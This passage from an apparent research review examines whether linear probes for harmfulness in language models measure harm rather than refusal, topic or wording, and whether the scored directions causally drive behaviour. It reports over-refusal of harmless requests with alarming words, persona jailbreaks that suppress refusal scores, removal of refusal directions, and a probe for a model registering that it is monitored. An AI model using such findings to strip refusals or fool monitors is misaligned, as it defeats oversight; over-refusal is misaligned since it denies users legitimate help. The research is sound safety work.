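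Weng and colleagues also found that harmless requests the models refused had higher harmfulness scores than those they answered. This is compatible with the clusters Zhao and colleagues found, since a request can move towards the harmful cluster and still be closer to the harmless one. The higher scores mean that some unnecessary refusals may begin with an overestimate of harm.

### What a low cosine can show

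Many studies support the distinction by reporting that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later position. The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by 5.01 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.999 if the scores are normally distributed. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, the cosine between harmfulness and the change that accompanies refusal did not exceed 0.10 at any layer.

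The figure depends heavily on how researchers build the directions. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it both in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply.

| Study | Model | Where the two directions come from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Harmfulness at the instruction token, refusal further on | 0.16 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Both during the model's reasoning | 0.49 |
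| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | Both at the instruction token | 0.98 |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Instruction token and last chat marker, most layers | 0.05–0.17 |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Both in the reply, layer 27 | 0.69 |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Both in the reply, layer 27 | 0.27 |

Neither extreme for GPT-OSS shows whether the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson considers the 0.98 close to a tautology, because the two directions at that token come from overlapping sets of requests. The low values may reflect only a difference in token position. Chua and colleagues computed their prompt directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at both positions, and a model can hold the same information along different directions at different tokens. Llorente-Saguer's max-pooled and last-token directions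 also came from the same labels and were far apart, yet each still ranked requests by harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to the type of activation used to compute the other.

A cosine also has to be compared with the cosine that random directions would give, which depends on how the activations vary. Just before the reply, the activations in Reblitz-Richardson's four models varied in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At that point in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, 5 per cent of random directions with matching variation would have a cosine above 0.41. Two random directions in the model's full activation space would have a cosine of about 0.012, and against that baseline even 0.1 can indicate a real relationship.

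The angle between two directions doesn't determine how strongly their scores are correlated. Suppose harmful requests have average activations of (3, 3) and harmless ones (−3, −3), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. If one score is the first coordinate and the other is the second, their directions are at right angles. But the scores correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, across equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and at zero among harmful requests alone. To test whether two scores measure different properties, researchers therefore need to compare them on requests that are equally harmful but differ in whether the model refuses.

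*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) withdraws an earlier conclusion that refusal depends on a separate feature from harm. Kwon had inferred this from a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions on XSTest. He then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words, using 120 of each kind. The model refused all the harmful requests, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59 per cent of the harmless requests that contained such words, though those requests had an average harmfulness score of only 0.23 out of 1. Most of the mismatches between harm and refusal on XSTest were mistaken refusals like these, so the "refusal" direction had partly captured alarming language. Kwon now concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm.

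Cases where one property changes without the other are better evidence than the angle between two directions. Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks asking the model to play a persona left Llama's harmfulness score high but suppressed its refusal score, while jailbreaks that rewrite the request lowered the harmfulness score but not the refusal score. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening Llama 3.1's recognition of harm rarely made it refuse. In 90.5 per cent of cases, it instead wrote something darker and added a warning.

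There is also evidence for a third property, the ability to produce harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that pruning can impair this ability while leaving the model's detection of harm intact. Researchers could also impair either refusal or harmful generation without impairing the other. A parameter score based on harmful replies may therefore measure a property that harmfulness and refusal probes do not.

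### One property or several

Even when separated from refusal, harmfulness may not be a single property. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Harmfulness directions seem to vary less between languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports cosines of about 0.90 between the directions for English and Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages.

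Researchers tracked category directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of training. They used seven categories from BeaverTails, with 1,000 harmful requests each, and took harmless requests from the same source throughout. The directions never merged into one. Drugs, financial crime, violence and non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Fine-tuning on example conversations moved the directions for privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm.

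The untrained model's directions already showed much the same grouping, which must come from the words and format of the requests. The distances between categories may therefore partly reflect how people phrase requests about privacy and violence.

The closeness of the directions is also hard to interpret, because each one subtracts the same harmless average. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the average activations for two categories of harm and $\mu_0$ the harmless average. If the three vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, then

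$$\cos(\mu_a - \mu_0,\; \mu_b - \mu_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Two unrelated categories could therefore have directions only 60 degrees apart. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) has a related problem. It trained a separate probe to distinguish each of 55 subcategories from Alpaca instructions, and almost all the probes were accurate. But a single general harmfulness direction might also have been accurate for all 55.

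Comparing harmful requests only with one another avoids the shared baseline. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout on 10,583 harmful prompts to identify ten categories from the last prompt token. Its average AUROC was 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. But the average was already 0.903 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the difference between categories may come from vocabulary.

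Different directions can also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of requests the model lacked the ability to fulfill. Steering with any of them had much the same effect on refusals of harmful and harmless requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* concludes that models use a shared mechanism to generate different types of harmful content. Most plausibly, harmfulness has a common component and several category-specific ones, though it is unclear how much the category-specific components reflect harm rather than topic.

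If different categories of harm have different directions, a single score can hide a serious weakness. A general difference-in-means direction is an average of the category directions, weighted by each category's share of the training data, so a rare category has little influence on it even if it lies far from the others. The overall AUROC is also a weighted average, taken over the harmful requests in the test set. If 90 per cent of them come from categories where the AUROC is 0.98 and the other 10 per cent concern privacy, where it is 0.60, the overall AUROC is 0.94, which looks good even though the score barely distinguishes harmful privacy requests from harmless ones.

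A single average can also hide changes between models. Fine-tuning might make a model better at recognising violence and worse at recognising fraud, but leave its average score the same. Researchers would need to report scores by category to see these changes. They would also need to include harmless requests on the same topics, because otherwise a category score might only measure whether the model recognises the topic.

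## Telling harmfulness apart from topic and wording

Harmful requests tend to share topics and turns of phrase, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether its score depends on them. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be 1 for texts with the target property, here harmfulness, and 0 for the rest. Let $N$ be 1 for texts with a nuisance attribute, such as being about chemistry. Now compare two scores:

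$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The first score is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. The second is at least 1 for harmful requests and at most $\alpha$ for harmless ones. Both therefore rank every harmful request above every harmless one and have an AUROC of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

| Request | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about chemistry | 1 | 1.5 |
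| Harmful, about something else | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, about chemistry | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, about something else | 0 | 0 |

If someone rewrites a harmless chemistry question as a gardening question, the first score stays at 0 and the second falls from 0.5 to 0. This difference can matter in practice even though both scores have the same AUROC. Real scores are noisy, and with the second score, harmless chemistry questions would be the most likely to cross the threshold by accident.

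### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein then measured how much real probes depend on a nuisance, in four settings that concern sentiment or occupation:

- In restaurant reviews, the target is the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is their opinion of the food.
- In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance is their gender.
- In Amazon product reviews, the target is a negative opinion and the nuisance is a negation, such as "not" or "never".
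- In Amazon reviews again, the nuisance is a first-person word, such as "I" or "my".

For each setting, Klein fitted 70 directions to activations from Qwen2.5-7B and 70 to activations from Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer and the fitting method. The test edits were meant to change the nuisance without changing the target. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits. A language model made the others, for example by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two judge models checked the edits, and the main results use only those that both accepted. One of the judges had also written edits. In a sample of restaurant edits with human labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct.

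The measure of dependence is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score when only the nuisance changes}}{\text{average difference in score between the two target classes}}$$

A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class would. The value is positive when the score moves the way the training data would suggest. The table includes only directions whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, after training on data where the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of texts.

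| Target and nuisance | Accepted edits | $\text{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\text{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 86 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 1,451 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion and first person | 736 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion and negation | 834 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Equally accurate probes could differ several-fold in how much they depended on the nuisance. For one service probe, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the score 83 per cent of the way to the other service class. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of only 0.01 to 0.06. AUROC did not reliably predict dependence on the nuisance either. Among the more accurate directions, its rank correlation with $\text{CF}_N$ ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model.

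Most of the dependence came from the training data. When Klein trained the probes on samples in which the nuisance and target were unrelated, the average shift nearly disappeared for occupation and for both kinds of Amazon review. It also shrank for the restaurant reviews, but still reached 0.28 for some Qwen probes, perhaps because the model's directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

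The two Amazon settings show that a probe can learn to depend on a nuisance that has no natural connection with the target. Negations appear in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, whereas first-person words are about equally common in both. When the training sample linked each nuisance to the target equally strongly, the probes depended on first-person words at least as much as on negations.

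Harmfulness probes have this problem with several confounds at once, because datasets such as AdvBench and Alpaca differ in subject matter and phrasing as well as punctuation.

An appendix reports a test on the toxicity of online comments, which is closer to harmfulness. The nuisance variable is whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. With the 90 per cent correlation, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, but a score that detected only the mention would have had an AUROC of 0.90. On toxic comments without a mention and harmless comments with one, the most accurate probes had AUROCs of only 0.29 to 0.43, meaning that they usually ranked the harmless comments above the toxic ones. Training without the correlation raised these AUROCs to between 0.81 and 0.84.

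The edits are weaker evidence here. Swapping one group for another moved the scores by 24 to 50 per cent of the gap between toxic and non-toxic comments, but the judges accepted only 13 per cent of the swaps in one direction and 29 per cent in the other. Changing the group in a comment about discrimination can change what the comment claims, and perhaps how toxic it is, a problem that ranking unedited comments avoids.

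### Harmless sentences in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested harmfulness probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98 per cent. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets left out of training. The probes correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another instruction dataset. But they flagged at most 43 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and at most 31 per cent of those in HarmBench, where one probe flagged none.

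The choice of threshold partly explains this collapse. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share that scores above the threshold. That share can fall even when the scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer's probes, for example, ranked HarmBench requests well without training on them.

The form of the prompts may also have contributed to the failure. BeaverTails and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while AdvBench's prompts are commands, like many of Alpaca's harmless instructions. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from commands would fail in a similar way.

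Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers using only the frequencies of words and short phrases. On familiar data, these classifiers did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracies of 84 to 100 per cent, usually above 95. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, report that word-count classifiers had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 public safety datasets where they could run the test. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a probe measures anything beyond vocabulary.

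To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, the figure fell to between 0 and 17 per cent. The form of the sentence therefore had a large effect on the score.

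But this doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm. In the training data, sentences of this form always had a harmful label, so training didn't penalize the probes for relying on the form. Some of the replacements may also have been odd, and odd sentences may produce odd activations. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

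Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their main axes of variation, and the original requests overlapped with the harmless versions. This suggests that harmfulness isn't one of the largest sources of variation between these prompts. A direction with less variation could still separate the two groups, but this kind of plot would not show it.

They think the models themselves understand harm, because three of them classified 96.5 to 100 per cent of prompts correctly when asked directly. This is not conclusive, since the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where vocabulary also accounts for much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Asking the models about the bomb and bread sentences would be a better test.

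### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A matched pair contains a harmful and a harmless request on the same dangerous topic. For example, one request asks for help deploying malware and the other asks for help analysing it after an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 such pairs, divided into a main set of 70 and three other sets. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all.

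Schwarz's main probes, which were similar to Llorente-Saguer's, used difference-in-means with max pooling. Schwarz trained them on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz also trained text-only classifiers on the same requests, using counts of words or short character sequences, and then trained new classifiers on the pairs themselves.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on AdvBench and XSTest | AUROC on the 70 pairs |
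|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Probes, three models | Matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | Matched pairs | – | 0.954–0.955 |

In the last two rows, both requests in a pair were always in the same part of the data, so no classifier was trained on one and tested on the other. Results for the original probes were similar on the three other sets, where AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344.

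With the threshold set to catch about 95 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests, the probes caught 66 to 70 of the 70 paired harmful requests but also blocked 48 to 69 of their 70 harmless partners. Yet they blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. Many of those requests, such as how to kill a Python process, use alarming words about an ordinary subject. Doing well on XSTest therefore shows that a probe doesn't react to single words, but not that it can distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one on the same topic.

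Within a pair, the probes usually ranked the two requests correctly, in 58 to 65 of the 70 cases. A score can do this and still have no useful threshold if the topic also affects it. Suppose a score adds 1 for harm and 0, 2 or 4 for how dangerous the topic sounds:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 3 | 2 |
| Explosives | 5 | 4 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but the AUROC is only 0.67 (6/9) because the harmless explosives question scores higher than two of the harmful requests. Any threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also blocks at least two of the three harmless ones.

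Choosing a new threshold from matched pairs helped only somewhat. On pairs not used to choose the threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 23 to 33 per cent. Other kinds of probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca made the opposite error of missing harmful requests. At their own thresholds, they caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests, though they blocked no more than 21 per cent of the harmless partners.

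The pairs aren't perfectly matched. A language model that labelled each request separately agreed with Schwarz on 94 per cent of them. But when it compared the two requests in each pair, it judged only 72 per cent of pairs to have the same form. The harmful and harmless requests may therefore differ in style as well as in what they ask for, which could explain why word counts did so well after training on the pairs.

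### Missing from the activations, or from the training contrast?

These failures may occur because activations contain only surface patterns, in which case no probe could do much better. Or activations may distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the probe could fit its training data without separating that distinction from topic and wording.

The recovery Schwarz found seems to favour the second explanation but doesn't establish it. Classifiers based on word counts recovered almost as well as the probes, and a separate comparison found no measurable advantage for activations over text alone. Both kinds of classifier could have learned patterns typical of the language models that drafted the pairs. Probes trained on the main set reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets, but those pairs came from a similar process.

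Differences in word counts can also reflect differences in harmfulness. If one request asks how to deploy malware and another asks how to analyse it, the words "deploy" and "analyse" make the first harmful and the second harmless. A classifier that relies on those words is using relevant evidence, though it would fail on a request to analyse a hospital's network for ways to break in. A nuisance test has to rule out dependence on words that could change without making the request more or less harmful.

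Probes trained without labels from the pairs give better support for the second explanation. Schwarz trained them on about 3,000 more varied requests, covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark described. In three models, the probes' AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974, and the harmful request scored higher in every pair. But with a threshold chosen on the varied requests, the probes still blocked 13 to 26 per cent of the harmless partners. They also used the chat format and mean pooling, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the training data.

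Tests that make surface cues less useful also suggest that activations contain information about more than wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Its prompts combined the same sentence templates with harmful and harmless actions of similar length. A probe limited to surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. A probe on the component that controls how much each token changes the running state reached 0.95, and a probe on the layer's output reached 0.99.

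The actions still had to be worded differently. If the same actions appeared in both training and test prompts, the probe may have learned which phrases were dangerous, and a surface probe that ignored those phrases couldn't have matched it. In a harder test that left the most difficult XSTest category out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.78, which is still above chance but a much weaker result.

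*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used a stronger text baseline and left out whole types of prompt. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts from other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes therefore beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

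Wu and Wei tried to remove wording as a cue on a much larger scale. They had Claude use public harmful requests to write roughly 520,000 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request that differ by as few words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one asks about "stage money" notes. A program tracked words that kept appearing in only one kind of request, so that later pairs could use them in the other kind.

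Some imbalance remained. When the writing was finished, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing cut the difference to 7,377.

On these pairs, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell with model size in all five model families. Word counts don't depend on the model, so this improvement suggests that larger models represent something useful beyond the counts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because larger models also have longer activation vectors, and the extra coordinates might let a probe detect vocabulary more precisely.

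The second explanation fits the evidence better. Klein removed most of the dependence on several nuisances by changing only the training sample, which would have been impossible if the activations had held only those nuisances. For harmfulness, the evidence comes mainly from the controlled prompts, and the small margins on OR-Bench suggest that much of what current probes use is available from the text alone.

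### Checks for a discriminant claim

Researchers can run some checks without editing any text, as long as they have labels for the nuisance. Klein's leakage measure asks how well the score $s$ predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label:

$$\text{Leak} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \left|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5\,\right|$$

The result is 0 if the score gives no information about the nuisance within either class and 0.5 if it identifies the nuisance perfectly. A second check, the conflict test, calculates the AUROC for the target using only texts where the nuisance suggests the wrong label, such as harmless requests about weapons and harmful ones about gardening. This test can't establish validity alone, because a score that reversed the nuisance would get a perfect AUROC.

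These checks can also help researchers choose a better probe. When Klein selected probes by the conflict test instead of by ordinary AUROC, dependence on food, gender and first-person words fell by 0.02 to 0.15, while AUROC fell by no more than 0.012 on average. Selecting by leakage was less reliable and slightly increased dependence on negations. Removing the nuisance direction from the activations before training helped more. For occupation in Qwen, it reduced the effect of gender from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no change in AUROC.

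Another approach is to remove the easy cases from the test set. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 adversarial prompts labelled harmful and repeatedly kept the half that a word-count classifier was worst at separating from harmless ones, which left 13,527. But the labels came from the original dataset, and this kind of filter may favour mislabelled prompts, since a harmless prompt labelled harmful is also hard to separate. Someone would need to recheck a sample of the labels by hand.

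A claim that a score measures harmfulness and not topic or wording should report at least the following:

1. The nuisances that the researchers tested, and how strongly each one goes with harm in the training data. For chat models, these should include readiness to refuse.
2. The AUROC of the best text-only classifier on the same training and test split, and on at least one dataset from another source. Single words may be too weak a baseline. On XSTest, short character sequences scored 0.73 and single words 0.68. A content-free direction is a useful second baseline.
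3. Leakage and the conflict test for each nuisance.
4. The effect of edits that change only the nuisance, next to the effect of placebo edits of similar size. Both the average change and the average absolute change matter, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. In the restaurant reviews, after training without the correlation, the median figures for Qwen were 0.07 and 0.25.
5. Results on matched pairs, including the AUROC, the share of pairs in the right order, and both error rates at a threshold chosen on other data. Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare.
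6. Who wrote and checked the pairs and edits, and how often independent human reviewers agreed that only the intended attribute had changed.

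## Whether the model uses what the score reads

A harmfulness score could pass every test for refusal, topic and wording but still come from a direction that has no effect on the model's replies. How much this matters depends on what people use the score for.

### Two causal claims

On the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, a score is a valid measurement only if the property causes it, so that making a request more harmful raises its score. An intervention has a different requirement, that the scored direction or parameters cause the behaviour, so that changing them changes what the model does. For example, a thermometer can measure a fever because the fever raises its reading, although cooling the thermometer doesn't treat the fever.

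Researchers can test what causes the score by editing the text, without changing activations directly. *Probing is not enough; a validity audit for any probe*, a forum post, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being monitored. Deleting one tag in the prompt that identified free-tier users reduced the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of the same length reduced it only to 0.88, so the probe had been reading the tag.

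Whether the scored direction or parameters affect behaviour matters only for some uses of a score:

| Use of the score | Must the scored direction or parameters affect behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Flagging harmful requests | No |
| Measuring the model's own judgment | Yes, but the behaviour need not be refusal |
| Steering a model away from harmful replies | Yes |
| Protecting safety parameters during fine-tuning | Yes |
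| Explaining why a model refused | Yes, and in the unmodified model |

A monitor can be most useful when the signal it reads does not affect the reply. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some layers to save compute, a probe at layer 20 classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous, but the model still answered those 62 harmfully. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, accepts that a feature can be useful for detection even if steering with it fails, though the failure does weaken claims about mechanism.

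### Adding, removing and exchanging

Let $a$ be an activation, $d$ a direction of length 1, and $a_s$ the activation for another input. The three standard tests replace $a$ with a new activation and run the rest of the model on it. In the example, $a = (1, 2)$, $a_s = (5, 3)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and the strength $\alpha$ is 3.

| Test | New activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | $a + \alpha d$ | (4, 2) |
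| Removing | $a - (d \cdot a)\,d$ | (0, 2) |
| Exchanging | $a + (d \cdot a_s - d \cdot a)\,d$ | (5, 2) |

Adding a direction to the model's activations shows whether it can change behaviour, but not whether the model normally uses it, because a large addition can produce activations that no real text would. Large additions in arbitrary directions can also change behaviour, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

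In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and the model always wrapped them in unwanted formatting marks. Adding one direction stopped this on every query and left all the answers correct, while none of the 100 random directions used as controls had any effect. The direction that worked also distinguished wrapped from clean output.

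Their other test, on invented facts, turned out differently. The model's activations perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about made-up ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". But adding the difference-in-means direction between the two groups made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

Controls matter just as much when researchers subtract a direction. In the forum post's test of a refusal direction, adding it raised the refusal rate to 98 per cent, at least 34 percentage points above every control. Subtracting it changed the rate by 18 points, but subtracting a direction at right angles to it changed the rate by 17.

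Adding a direction can also fail because the model lacks the behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe detected harm with an AUROC of 1.00 in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model that rarely refuses harmful requests. Strengthening the model's refusal direction never produced refusals, and at high strengths the text became incoherent. This is little evidence against the harm probe, because the model had hardly any refusal behaviour to strengthen.

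Removing a direction is meant to show whether the model's behaviour depends on it. In the forum post, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 79 to 47 per cent, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 points. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a larger effect, with the average log-odds of refusal falling from 4.9 to −4.1. For a single prompt, that would mean the probability of refusal fell from about 99 to 2 per cent. But when Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3, refusals rose from 62 to 78 per cent. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way.

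The model may also hold the same information in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. A model whose performance barely changes after such a removal may therefore still be using the information. A collapse in performance is also inconclusive, because the removal may have damaged something else. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed what it found, using random subspaces of the same dimension as controls. Some representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task.

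Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even when removing that direction has little effect. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding directions for two kinds of sycophancy reproduced 98 and 86 per cent of the change in behaviour, but removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed less than 7 per cent. Later layers may also rebuild a signal that researchers removed at an earlier layer.

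Random directions are less informative as controls for removal than for addition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A fairer control would remove a component about as large as the one along the real direction.

Exchanging the component along $d$ between two inputs keeps it within the range that real texts produce. It also gives a specific prediction, that the model should treat a request about cakes as more dangerous when it receives the harmfulness component of a request about bombs. But if the two inputs hardly differ along $d$, the exchange hardly changes the activation, so a null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

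All three tests can damage unrelated abilities, so researchers also need to check the model's performance on ordinary tasks. That may not be enough, since steering that reduces unnecessary refusals can leave general abilities intact but make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Accurate probes that find the wrong direction

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, trained a probe that could read calendar dates almost perfectly from a model's activations. Removing the probe's direction left the model's answers about durations unchanged, but removing a different subspace at the same layer made them collapse.

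The way researchers fit a probe can cause this kind of failure. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then swapped two people's activation components along the fitted direction and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the other person's. They compared directions fitted by linear regression, with and without a penalty on large weights, and a direction trained directly on the results of swaps.

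| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training on exchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The regression without a penalty had the lowest reading error, but its exchange error of 13.7 was the same as with no exchange. Emneby and colleagues measured the reading errors on the same 8,000 prompts they used for fitting, which makes the regression without a penalty look more accurate than it is.

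Their explanation starts from the weight that regression gives to each main axis of variation in the activations:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\text{cov}$ is the covariance between the axis and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of texts. Suppose there are 8,000 texts and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One axis has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Another axis has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target, but in a sample of this size its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.0001 by chance.

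| | Weight without a penalty | Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Related axis | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated axis | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated axis has such small variance that it gets about twice the weight of the related one. The penalty nearly eliminates that weight. Emneby and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by the effect of exchanges rather than by accuracy. Harmfulness probes usually use logistic regression. This formula doesn't directly apply to it, but a penalty chosen for accuracy could cause a similar problem.

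Even when a direction affects behaviour, its largest components may not be responsible for the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

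| What they removed | Answers that switched between "True" and "False" |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly both ways | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing 54 features that ranked highly both ways switched 27 per cent of answers. The size of the change doesn't explain the pattern, because the 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the 16 that ranked highly both ways. The model gave valid answers throughout.

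Alignment alone was a poor guide partly because it doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by alignment and activity together, removing them switched 17.6 per cent of answers. But the model didn't become more honest. In one test of the features ranked highly both ways, 86 of the 90 switches were from "True" to "False". The main results also come from a single layer of one model.

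The best method for fitting a direction may depend on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high-stakes situations, while difference-in-means gave the best steering directions. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. In *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, another forum post, removing the difference-in-means refusal direction from Gemma-2 raised refusals by 3 percentage points. The author then refitted the direction after removing the largest source of variation within each group, and removing this new direction cut refusals by 17 points. The original direction probably mixed refusal with something else, as the difference-in-means direction mixed harm with formality in the earlier two-coordinate example.

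A direction can also classify better than chance without affecting behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested three models by removing directions associated with giving way under pressure. Removing the directions with AUROCs of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the weaker one was significantly better than chance. Removing one with an AUROC of 0.778 reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish an AUROC threshold for affecting behaviour, and high accuracy isn't enough either, since the detector that Galeone and colleagues found for invented facts was perfect but unhelpful.

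### Readability and control during training

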